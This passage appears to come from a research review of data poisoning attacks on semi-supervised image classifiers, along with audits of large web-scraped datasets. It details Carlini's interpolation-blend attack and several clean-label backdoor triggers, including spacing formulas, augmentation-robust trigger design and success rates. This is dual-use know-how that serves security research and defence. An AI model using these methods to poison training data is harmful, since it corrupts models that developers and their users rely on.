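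Smaller collections have had similar problems. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* concerns NudeNet, a set of images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the set's more than 700,000 pictures included more than 120 images of identified or known victims. More than 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset. The rate of such images is about one in 5,800, so even a modest human review, such as the same spot check of 3,000 pictures, would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one.

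*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. It found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. CommonPool's makers had used software to find faces so that the download program could blur them. In their own test, the software found about 90.5% of faces, and the audit estimates that it missed faces in at least 100 million images. At this scale, even an error rate that looks acceptable in a test leaves far more misses than the few thousand an attacker needs.

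No attacker is known to have added any of this material, and its presence doesn't show that a model trained on it would make a planted error. For very large collections, the audits support the cost argument's central claim that no person examined each item before release. They are less informative about a company that builds its own unlabeled set of 50,000 images. They also describe published lists, which developers may filter again before training. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it had done so with the LAION data, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

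### Human checks and machine-written labels

Labeled collections also contain material that their makers tried to exclude. DomainNet is a set of extensively human-annotated web images, divided into photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings. In several parts of DomainNet, including the one for photographs, the classifiers assigned at least 5% of the images to the kind that part was meant to exclude.

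These misfits are not necessarily mislabeled, since a drawing of a dog can correctly be labeled "dog", and the classifiers also make mistakes. But people can usually tell a photograph from a drawing at a glance. A review that leaves one obvious misfit in every twenty images gives little assurance that it would remove poison present in one of every thousand. LAION-400M had no human filtering by image style.

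In some large collections, models now do the labeling that once made labeled data expensive. Recaptioning means replacing a web image's original caption with one written by a model. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* describes a corpus of 325.6 million caption rows, which would take a person about 450,000 hours to read at five seconds each. The audit therefore uses another model as a judge, which answers questions about a picture without seeing its caption. *Theia* combines machine-written captions with automated validation for its disaster images. A caption in either collection does not mean that a person has looked at the picture.

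A caption or label from a model is similar to a pseudo-label. The main difference is that the labeling model has usually finished training, so its outputs stay fixed while the new model learns. In that case, an attacker can't use the feedback loop of semi-supervised learning to spread a wrong label from one image to its neighbours. Poison that naturally belongs to the target class doesn't depend on that loop, because a competent labeling model will give it the label the attacker wants, as a human would.

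Machine labeling blocks some of the attacks that depend on wrong pseudo-labels, but not all of them. It also weakens any comparison that assumes people have reviewed the labeled data.

### Deliberate interference and missing reports

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

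LAION-400M was harder to check because only numerical summaries of the original images survived. By August 2022, about 183 million images, spread over 4.2 million domains, no longer matched their summaries closely. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing that looked malicious. In 2023 they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (Carlini, 2023), a talk on the same work, contrasts about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes poisoning at this scale as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", which is a judgment about capability rather than a record of attacks.

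Some people openly try to spoil training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art website ArtStation, where users uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to contaminate the data for future image generators. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nightshade, a program that alters artworks to mislead such generators, was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. The download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many reached a training set.

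Zhang and colleagues traced text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty code and prose to web crawlers, and from programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, all three operated by the tools' developers. The archive contained no such output from five other sites. One generated page also appeared in FineWeb, a published training dataset for language models, in a part with more than 443 million documents.

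In these confirmed cases, deliberately disruptive material reached an archive and, once, a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so damage to a model has not been confirmed. Their tests do show why filters are a weak defence against it. They ran Poison Fountain's code through a reconstruction of the filters that selected training data for StarCoder2, a family of language models for program code. These filters check the form of code but do not test whether it works, and 93.6% of the poisoned code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. People who read a sample of the poisoned code found defects in two thirds of it.

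The researchers also used six language models to look for the defects. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the human readers' agreement with each other was 0.92. At least for this material, using a model instead of human readers would have made the inspection much less useful.

None of these incidents involved poisoning only the unlabeled data of a deployed semi-supervised classifier. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful targeted or backdoor attack leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so one planted mistake is hard to tell from the others, and the attacker's chosen input may not even be in the test set.

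Outsiders are even less able to notice poisoning. Hong and colleagues point out that companies often do not disclose their training data, so nobody else can search it for poison or tell whether a product learned from pseudo-labels. Published data can also be difficult to trace. Poison Fountain produces new text for every request, so investigators cannot find its output by looking for copies of a known document.

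The search of CC-3M is more informative than a lack of reported attacks, because it could have caught an attacker who bought one of the larger domains and swapped in visibly different pictures. It would have missed poison uploaded before the original crawl, since those pictures would not have changed.

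## Experiments that make a model misclassify one chosen input

Carlini showed in experiments presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021 that an attacker who adds images to a model's unlabeled training data can make the model misclassify a chosen image. His attack, Interpolation Consistency Poisoning, uses a series of unlabeled images that gradually fade from a correctly labeled picture of the target class into the chosen image.

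### How the label moves along the series

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a truck as a bird. Adding that photograph to the unlabeled set doesn't help. It resembles the other trucks, so the model gives it the pseudo-label "truck" and trains on that, which if anything reinforces the correct classification. Adding a single blend of the truck with a bird also fails. The blend gets the label "truck" if it looks more like a truck to the model, and a blend that looks enough like a bird to be labeled "bird" is too different from the photograph to change how the model classifies the photograph.

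The attacker therefore adds a whole series. Let x′ be a bird picture from the victim's labeled set, called the source image, and let x* be the truck photograph. Each poisoned image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

At α = 0 the blend is the bird, and at α = 1 it is the truck. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the bird and 80 in the truck has a brightness of 170 at α = 0.25. The attacker puts the whole series into the unlabeled set, including unlabeled copies of both originals. Earlier attacks on clustering, in which software sorts unlabeled data into groups, used a similar series of intermediate points to make two groups merge.

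In FixMatch, the label "bird" then spreads as follows:

1. The model learns from the labeled set that the source image is a bird.
2. The first few blends look almost exactly like the source, so they soon pass the confidence threshold with "bird" as their pseudo-label.
3. Training on them makes the model more confident about the next few blends, which pass the threshold in turn.
4. A blend from the middle of the series contains as much truck as bird. But the model already treats the images just before it as birds, so it gives this one the same label.
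5. The label reaches the truck photograph. The model trains on "bird" for that photograph too, and gives the same answer when it meets the photograph after training.

Carlini gives two reasons why a label passes from one image to the next. First, a small change to an image usually changes a neural network's output only slightly (the network has a low Lipschitz constant on average). Second, training with augmentation strengthens this tendency.

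He checked the explanation by saving the model's predictions after every epoch, or round of training. In the run he plotted, the model at first gave every poisoned image a 10% probability of belonging to the target class, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs it recognised the source image, and later the blend at α = 0.25. At epoch 80 it began to put the chosen input in the target class. By the end, every image in the series had the label the attacker wanted. This order fits the explanation, but it comes from a single successful run.

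The training data includes the exact photograph that the model is later tested on. Carlini measured success only on that photograph, so his results don't show whether the model would also classify a second picture of the same truck as a bird.

### Spacing the images

The attacker has to decide how to space the 50 blends that a poison rate of 0.1% allows on CIFAR-10. Carlini draws the values of α at random from a density function, which sets how crowded the series is at each point. The best of the eleven functions he tried was 1.5 − x, where x stands for the position along the series. Its value is 1.5 at the source and 0.5 at the chosen input, so images are three times as dense at the source end. The function integrates to 1 between 0 and 1, and the expected number of images in the half nearer the source is

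$$50\int_0^{0.5}(1.5-x)\,dx = 50\,(0.75-0.125)\approx 31$$

The half farther from the source gets about 19 blends. By quarters, starting from the source, the counts are roughly 17, 14, 11 and 8. Neighbouring blends are about 0.013 apart at the source end and 0.04 apart at the other end. The pixel in the example changes by 120 brightness levels over the whole series, or about 1.6 levels per image at the source end and 4.8 at the other.

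The table compares five of the functions. The second and third columns give the expected number of images, out of 50, near each end of the series. The later columns show how many of Carlini's eight attempts succeeded at each of three poison rates, using FixMatch with 40 labels.

| Density | First quarter | Last tenth | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − x | 17 | 2.8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
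| 1 − x | 22 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 (even) | 12.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x | 3 | 9.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (1 − x)² | 29 | under 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

With (1 − x)², the label usually spread to about α = 0.9 and stopped, because there were hardly any images beyond that point. With x, it usually stopped near the source, where only three images cover the first quarter of the distance. Whenever it spread past 0.25, it reached the target. The choice of function matters less with more poison. At 0.5% poison, or 250 images, each of the eleven functions succeeded in at least six of eight trials.

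In notes from a graduate seminar, *CY 7790, Lecture 10*, Abascal and Chaudhari (2021) describe the choice of function as trial and error. Carlini did try to calculate the best spacing in two ways. He searched for the most useful place to insert each new image, and he also started with 500 images and removed them for as long as the attack kept working. Neither succeeded, because the effect of one image depends on which others are present.

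Even with good spacing, the bird label sometimes fails to spread all the way to the truck photograph. The model classifies the source image and some of the blends as birds, but at some point in training its predictions stop changing, and the truck photograph keeps its correct label. This can happen even when the bird label has spread 90% of the way. Carlini does not identify the cause.

For the same number of images, a single series always did better than several series from different source images. With several series, one could succeed if another failed, but dividing 50 images among five series would leave ten for each, with gaps about five times as wide. Adding random noise to the blends, so that close neighbours would not round to identical images, didn't help, and larger amounts made the results worse. Identical copies were useful because the model trains on them more often.

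### Success rates on three datasets

Carlini's main experiments test FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, except for UDA on STL-10. The models were trained with 40 labeled images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 on STL-10. He made eight attempts for each combination of method, dataset and poison rate, with randomly selected pairs of source image and chosen input. An attempt succeeded only if the model gave the chosen input the exact class the attacker wanted. Poisoning did not reduce clean accuracy.

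| Dataset and method | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 4/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| STL-10, MixMatch | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| All | 67% | 81% | 91% |

Seven successes in eight attempts, the result for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at 0.1%, is a rate of 87.5%. But if the true success rate is p, the chance of at least seven successes is

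$$8p^7(1-p)+p^8$$

This is 3.5% when p is one half, so a much weaker attack could occasionally produce the same result. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 99.7%. Results from such small samples are noisy. For example, Carlini reports two separate experiments on MixMatch with SVHN, 40 labels and 0.1% poison, and the attack succeeded four times in one and six times in the other.

The 7 out of 8 may also be slightly too high because of how Carlini chose the density function. He picked the best of eleven using FixMatch and 40 CIFAR-10 labels, the same setting as this result. The averages in the bottom row are more reliable because each is based on 64 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the interval around 67% would run from roughly 55% to 79%, but they are not fully independent because Carlini reused the same image pairs to make the methods easier to compare.

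Ordinary errors can explain only a few of the successes. Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of 48% on test images for MixMatch with 40 labels, the least accurate method on CIFAR-10. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a model trained without poison would assign an image to the attacker's chosen class about 5% of the time.

The poison rate seems to matter more than the number of poisoned images. At 0.1%, the attacker adds 50 images to CIFAR-10 and about 600 to SVHN, yet across the three methods, 17 of 24 attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 24 on SVHN. This is probably because training lasts for a fixed number of steps. With FixMatch's original batches of 448 unlabeled images, a rate of 0.1% puts at least one poisoned image into about 36% of the steps, regardless of the dataset's size.

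### Easy and difficult targets

To test whether some images are easier to attack than others, which eight attempts were too few to show, Carlini trained 1,600 more FixMatch models, one for each pairing of 40 source images with 40 chosen inputs. To save time, he removed half of the unlabeled set and trained for a quarter of the usual number of epochs. The poison rate was still 0.1%, which now meant about 25 images. The attack succeeded in 51% of the runs. Carlini attributes the lower success rate to the shorter training. Using only 25 blended images also left wider gaps between one blend and the next, which may have contributed.

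Success varied widely between chosen inputs. Some almost never ended up in the target class, while others did so with nearly any source image. Some source images worked against almost every input. The true class of the chosen input made little difference, but the target class seemed to matter a lot, with success rates of 85% for classes such as "bird" and "cat" and 25% for "horse". But each class had only four source images, so the horse pictures may have been poor sources.

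Carlini could not explain these differences or predict which source images would work without training models. He also tried letting the attacker add one correctly labeled image to the labeled set, but no version he tried worked better than choosing a good source image. Each full FixMatch run takes 20 hours on a graphics processor, so an attacker could test a few dozen source images but not thousands.

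Attacks on labeled data offer a possible explanation for the differences between chosen inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) slightly altered 1% of the training images without changing their labels. They tried to make the model misclassify 100 photographs of planes as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, with eight attempts for each combination of photograph and class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of attempts.

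They then trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 planes that the models classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time for the 50 they classified correctly least often. Some of the second group probably needed little or no poisoning, because clean models already misclassified them. The model's confidence at the end of training did not predict whether the attack would succeed. An image classified with near-certain confidence at the end could still be easy to poison if the model's predictions for it had been unstable earlier.

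This pattern could plausibly apply to Carlini's attack too, since an input whose label wavers should be easier to switch to the label spreading along the series. But Xu and colleagues did not test semi-supervised learning, and the pattern disappeared on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. They suspect that the models there had learned too little for the measure to be reliable. In their seminar notes, Abascal and Chaudhari mention another untested idea, that an image's distance from the bulk of the data affects how easy it is to poison.

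For a defender, the variation in the attack's success rate between photographs matters more than the average. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred photographs being misclassified can concentrate on the easy ones, while one who needs a particular photograph misclassified may find it almost impossible.

### Attacking without a labeled image

An attacker who has no image from the victim's labeled set can start from another picture of a bird, but the model must then predict its label too. When Carlini tried this, both ends of the series always received the same label, but it was usually neither "bird" nor "truck". A blend somewhere along the series passed the confidence threshold by chance with another label, such as "frog", and that label spread in both directions.

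He reduced the problem by using more series of blends to connect the source image to several additional images. These connections make the model more likely to label the source correctly before another label spreads to it. Across three methods and two datasets, the attack then succeeded in 17 of 48 attempts at a poison rate of 0.5% and in 24 of 48 at 1%. An attacker without a labeled image therefore needs many more poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, this attack needs about 500 to succeed half the time, while the basic attack succeeded about 70% of the time with 50.

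The models assigned the chosen input to some wrong class in every attempt. That is enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid the correct answer, for example to get a banned picture past a filter. For the weaker methods, however, this result is less convincing evidence that the poison worked. If these models had 40 labels, as in the main experiments, MixMatch would have misclassified nearly half of the CIFAR-10 inputs even without poisoning. FixMatch misclassifies only 11% to 14% of them with 40 labels, so its errors in every attempt are good evidence that the poison worked.

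### Blends that look natural

A pixel-by-pixel blend of a bird and a truck looks like a double exposure, and a person who saw it would probably throw it out. Carlini therefore also made the series with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an artificial picture. Small changes to the vector tend to change what the picture shows instead of fading one picture over another. For example, moving from the vector for a face looking left to the vector for a face looking right turns the head.

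The attacker finds two latent vectors, one from which the GAN generates a close match to the source image and one from which it generates a close match to the chosen input. The GAN then generates images from a series of vectors between the two. Because the GAN can't reproduce either original exactly, the attacker adds a short pixel-by-pixel blend at each end, between the real image and its generated counterpart.

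This attack succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and a poison rate of 1%. Carlini attributes the one failure to a less direct path between the two images. The result shows that the attack doesn't depend on crude blending, but the poison rate was ten times that of the basic attack, and he gives no result for a lower rate.

He also didn't ask people to look for the generated images. The seminar notes call them much harder to detect than pixel blends, but this judgment isn't based on a measurement. The GAN he used, a 2015 design, would probably leave visible flaws in photographs larger than those in CIFAR-10. Newer image generators would do better, but even if a picture halfway between a bird and a truck looks like a real photograph, a reviewer who asks which of the two it shows might reject it.

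### Models that start from known weights

Many developers start from a model that someone else has already trained and adapt it to their own data, a process called fine-tuning. If the starting weights are public, the attacker doesn't need a source image from the labeled set. The attacker can instead calculate the smallest change to the truck photograph that makes the starting model classify it as a bird, and use the altered photograph as the source:

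$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f_{\text{init}}(x^*+\delta)=y^*$$

Here δ is the change to the image, f_init is the starting model and y* is the target class. The altered image still looks very much like the original, so the label only has to spread between two similar images.

Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabeled data and gave its weights to the simulated attacker. He then changed 0.1% of the unlabeled set and continued training on the other half. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, which is no better than the basic attack's 7 of 8, although he describes it as more effective. Its clearer advantage is speed, since the model's classification of the chosen input changed soon after training resumed. The poisoned images should also be harder to spot, because each one is nearly identical to an ordinary photograph of a truck.

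Unlike the basic attack, this variant assumes that the attacker knows the exact starting weights. That assumption is reasonable when a developer announces which public model a product builds on.

### Accuracy and vulnerability

Carlini found that more accurate training methods seem to be easier to poison. He compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poison rate of 0.2%. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. Four older methods, Pseudo-Labeling, Virtual Adversarial Training, Mean Teacher and the Π-Model, reached accuracies of roughly 60% at best. The attack rarely succeeded against these four, and never against Mean Teacher.

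To test whether accuracy was responsible, Carlini gave the three newer methods a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps. This lowered their accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and the attack then succeeded less often. He suggests that better methods extract more meaning from unlabeled data, including poisoned data, and expects that future improvements in accuracy could make the problem worse.

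The experiment doesn't isolate accuracy, though, because shorter training also gives the label less time to spread along the series. In the run that Carlini plotted, the label took about 80 epochs to reach the chosen input, so training that ended much earlier would have prevented the attack whatever the model's accuracy. The older methods also learn from unlabeled images differently than the newer ones do. According to the comparison by Sohn and colleagues, Mean Teacher and the Π-Model neither sharpen their predictions nor reduce them to a single class. If the model gives a blend a 60% probability of being a bird, Mean Teacher trains toward roughly 60%, so the label could fade as it spreads along the series.

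Carlini considers whether he unintentionally designed the attack to suit recent methods, but thinks this is unlikely because the attack is so simple. However, he did choose the density function using FixMatch.

His tests with different numbers of labels give further reason for doubt. The next table shows successes on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.1%. The error rates in brackets are those that Sohn and colleagues measured without poison.

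| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5/8 (48%) | 4/8 (11%) | 1/8 (6%) |
| UDA | 5/8 (29%) | 5/8 (9%) | 2/8 (5%) |
| FixMatch | 7/8 (11–14%) | 7/8 (5%) | 7/8 (4%) |

MixMatch with 40 labels misclassifies almost half of all test images, yet the attack on it succeeded five times out of eight. Mean Teacher withstood twice the poison rate with 250 labels, where its error is 50% according to Carlini and 32% according to Sohn and colleagues. Low accuracy therefore cannot fully explain Mean Teacher's resistance. Carlini does not report attacking Mean Teacher with 4,000 labels, where its error is only 9%. That test would help to separate the effect of the method from the effect of its accuracy.

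High accuracy alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. MixMatch trained with 4,000 labels is more accurate than FixMatch trained with 40, but the attack succeeded once against MixMatch and seven times against FixMatch.

FixMatch was the easiest of the three methods to poison in almost every setting, and it is also the most accurate. This supports Carlini's warning that owners can't expect a more accurate method to protect them. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy causes vulnerability in general, because the comparison covers only a few methods, which differ in many other ways.

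Later experiments with backdoors don't settle the matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues' highest success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97%, against MixMatch, compared with 88% against FixMatch. But they gave MixMatch 4,000 labels and FixMatch 100, and used a stronger trigger against MixMatch. When they varied the target class, the backdoor mostly worked less well for classes that the model recognised poorly. They attribute this to fewer poisoned images receiving the intended pseudo-label. This fits a narrower version of Carlini's idea, in which the attack needs a model good enough to label the attacker's starting images correctly.

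### The effect of more labels

Adding labels makes a model more accurate, and in Carlini's experiments it often made the model harder to poison too. He explains that a model with more labels has to guess less. If the chosen input is a truck, for example, labeled trucks near it would also help the model keep classifying it correctly.

The benefit of more labels varies by training method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 to 4,000 labels reduced the number of successful attacks on MixMatch and UDA combined from 10 of 16 to 3 of 16, but made no difference for FixMatch. On SVHN, the total for all three methods fell only from 18 of 24 to 16 of 24, which could easily be chance. These results therefore give no evidence that a hundred times as many labels would help a FixMatch user against this attack.

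Shejwalkar and colleagues found that adding labels had no consistent effect on the success rate of backdoor attacks. With more labels, the rate fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, and rose and then fell on SVHN. It stayed above 70% throughout.

### Repetitions and later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Carlini's FixMatch experiments, so the success rates for this attack come from one researcher. The closest attempt is a small, undated student-style project, *Poisoning unlabeled Dataset for Semi Supervised Learning*, which tests an older method, the Ladder Network, on the MNIST handwritten digits. It tried to make the model misread 4s in general as 9s, rather than one chosen image. With pixel blends at a poison rate of 3%, the model misread 48% of the 4s as 9s, but its overall accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, which an owner might notice. At 1%, it misread 3.1%,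 hardly more than the 2.7% without poison. Blends made in a latent space, at 3%, raised the figure only to 9.3%. The project shows that blended images can mislead another kind of model, but it provides little evidence of how reliably they can change the label of a single input.

Recent research has moved away from single inputs. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) is about defending semi-supervised learning against backdoors. *C-Score* (2026) examines untampered unlabeled data that doesn't match the labeled data, and warns that a model's confidence can then become an unreliable sign that a pseudo-label is right. Carlini's attack exploits the same weakness.

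Blending has also had mixed results as a way to plant a backdoor. Connor and Emanuele blended images to influence the pseudo-labels of all the poisoned images at once, instead of spreading one label to one input. Shejwalkar and colleagues followed Carlini's design more closely. They made ten blends of each of ten pictures from the target class, ranging from the clean picture to a copy with a strong trigger. The model gave all 100 images the intended label but did not learn to respond reliably to the trigger. They suspect the trigger was too faint in many of the blends for those images to help the model learn it.

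## Experiments that plant a trigger through unlabeled images

A backdoor works only if the model learns to connect the trigger with the target class. In BadNets, the attacker creates this connection by labeling every image that carries the trigger as the target class. An attacker who can only add unlabeled images can't do that, so the model has to assign the target class to those images as a pseudo-label.

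In FixMatch, that pseudo-label also has to pass the confidence threshold, and enough of the trigger has to remain after strong augmentation, because the model trains on the strongly augmented copy.

Suppose the target class is "dog" and the attacker puts a trigger on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. If the model classifies them all correctly, 10% of them get the pseudo-label "dog", the same share as in the whole dataset, so the trigger doesn't help predict the label. If all 100 images show dogs and the model again classifies them correctly, the trigger predicts the label perfectly. An attacker can therefore use only images of dogs or try to make the model mislabel images of other classes as "dog", and researchers have tried both.

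### Disguised images from other classes

*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021), short for "deep hidden backdoor", describes an attack meant to make the model mislabel images. The attacker adds the trigger to each poisoned image, along with an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the pixels, calculated using a trained model, that makes a model misclassify the image. If the perturbation works, the model in training gives a perturbed image of a cat the pseudo-label "dog". Because the animal in the picture is still a cat, the trigger is a better clue to the label "dog" than the animal is, and the model should learn to rely on it. Yan and colleagues report that the attack was effective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

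Shejwalkar and colleagues (ICCV 2023) got much poorer results when they ran the DeHiB code themselves. They poisoned 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 100 images, and tested five training methods, including ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch. The table shows the attack success rate for an attacker who calculated the perturbation from the victim's labeled set, and for one who used the same number of labeled images picked at random from CIFAR-10.

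| Method | Victim's labeled set | Random labeled images |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 22.0% | 1.0% |
| ReMixMatch | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| UDA | 21.2% | 1.2% |
| FixMatch | 35.8% | 0.9% |
| FlexMatch | 16.9% | 1.2% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to augmentation. Shifting an image, changing its colours or blanking out a part can cancel the fragile adversarial perturbations, so the disguised cat gets the label "cat" again. FixMatch takes its pseudo-labels from weakly augmented copies, so strong augmentation affects them only indirectly, by teaching the model to disregard fine detail, including the perturbations that disguise the cat.

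Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, observed this process in DeNeB, a similar attack by some of the researchers behind DeHiB. During FixMatch training, the disguised images gradually moved into their correct classes.

But the victim used the same augmentation in both tests, so augmentation can't explain the difference between the table's two columns. For FixMatch, the only change was which 100 labeled images the attacker had. A model trained on so few images probably picks up many of their peculiarities, so a perturbation that fools the attacker's model is more likely to fool the victim's if both learned from the same 100.

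Feng and Li give another reason for the failure, which is that DeHiB and DeNeB assume the victim trains a model on the labeled set before adding the unlabeled images. FixMatch and similar methods normally start from random weights and use both sets from the beginning. When Feng and Li trained from scratch, DeNeB's success rate was between 8.5% and 9.3% for three methods.

Feng and Li's 9% probably includes test images that really belong to the target class. These make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and a model with about 90% accuracy that ignores the trigger would classify about nine in ten of them correctly, which gives 9% of the whole set. Feng and Li call the figure close to random guessing among ten classes, but a model that accurate isn't guessing. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out images of the target class, so their 1% and Feng and Li's 9% may describe the same failure.

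The original claim could be correct despite the later failures, because the experiments were run under different conditions. DeHiB may work for an attacker who has the victim's labeled set, against a victim who trains in two stages. The re-test gives little reason to think it works for an attacker who can only upload pictures. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* lists the same success rates of 35.8% for FixMatch and 16.9% for FlexMatch, but it reuses some earlier results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

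### Images that already belong to the target class

An attacker who uses only images of the target class, such as dogs, doesn't need to disguise them, because the model will label them "dog" anyway.

Feng and Li measured how much the class of the poisoned images matters by rerunning DeNeB with poison from the target class alone. Its success rate rose from 9.3% to 18.9% against FixMatch and from 8.5% to 30.1% against Mean Teacher. Their own attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with images of the target class, but 8.8% of the time with the same kind of trigger on images from other classes. Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that poison for semi-supervised learning should be clean-label.

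When attackers can write labels, a triggered cat labeled "dog" is more useful than a triggered dog labeled "dog", because the model must rely on the trigger to predict the label. In the unlabeled set, the same cat instead trains the model to associate the trigger with cats.

The trigger must also survive strong augmentation. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a clean-label version of BadNets whose trigger was a few small bright squares. The model gave the poisoned images the intended pseudo-label, but strong augmentation often cropped or covered the squares, so many of the training copies had no trigger. The attack succeeded in at most 15% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-100.

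Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried two attacks that use adversarial patterns as triggers, Narcissus and the label-consistent attack. Both were designed for labeled data, and neither had a success rate above 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The researchers argue that augmentation destroys these patterns too, and that the poisoned images then fail to get the target class as their pseudo-label. It is unclear why this would happen with Narcissus, since its poisoned images are pictures of the target class with a faint pattern calculated to make a model more confident of that class.

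From these failures, they concluded that a trigger should cover the whole image, withstand noise and repeat, so that any surviving piece is enough. These requirements seem too strict. Connor and Emanuele reached 90% against FixMatch with a trigger in only the four corners of the image. A single square patch reached 94.5%, but a patch with a quarter of its area reached only 1.4%. It seems to be enough for a good part of the trigger to be visible in most of the augmented copies.

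The amount of poison may explain much of the disagreement. Connor and Emanuele poisoned 1% of all training data, compared with 0.2% for Shejwalkar and colleagues, and found that their attack failed below 0.6%. They modelled their poison on the label-consistent attack, one of those that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested and rejected. Some of the attacks that "completely fail" in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison might have worked with more poisoned images.

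### A faint pattern over the whole image

In the attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues designed, the attacker lays a faint, regularly repeating pattern over each of a set of target-class pictures and adds them to the unlabeled data. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or calculate a perturbation.

The model learns the trigger late. At first it has learned only from the clean labeled set, so it doesn't associate the pattern with any class. It gives the poisoned dog images the pseudo-label "dog" because of their ordinary features. From then on, relying on any feature that predicts this label lowers the loss. The pattern is easier to learn than the dogs' own features because it is the same in every poisoned image, while the dogs differ in colour, pose and background. Strong augmentation may even help the attacker at this stage, since it can blank out a dog's head but can't easily remove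 a pattern that fills the picture. After training, the model classifies a truck with the pattern as a dog.

Shejwalkar and colleagues checked this order of events by tracking the poisoned images during training, with "horse" as the target class. In FixMatch, more and more of these images received the pseudo-label "horse", and the attack's success rate rose after a delay. In ReMixMatch, the model's confidence in "horse" stayed low at first, then climbed, and the success rate again rose afterward. ReMixMatch adjusts its predictions to keep the classes in their expected proportions, which could explain why its confidence was slow to rise.

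An experiment in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* also suggests that ordinary features compete with the trigger. The experiment compared two models trained on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data, one starting from random weights and the other from weights already trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The pretrained model, which started with useful features, was much less vulnerable, especially in the first 100,000 steps. Developers who start with a pretrained model may therefore be less exposed, although the experiment doesn't show that the protection lasts.

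The table gives the success rates of the repeating pattern. Poisoned images made up 0.2% of all training data, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where they made up 0.1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
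| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

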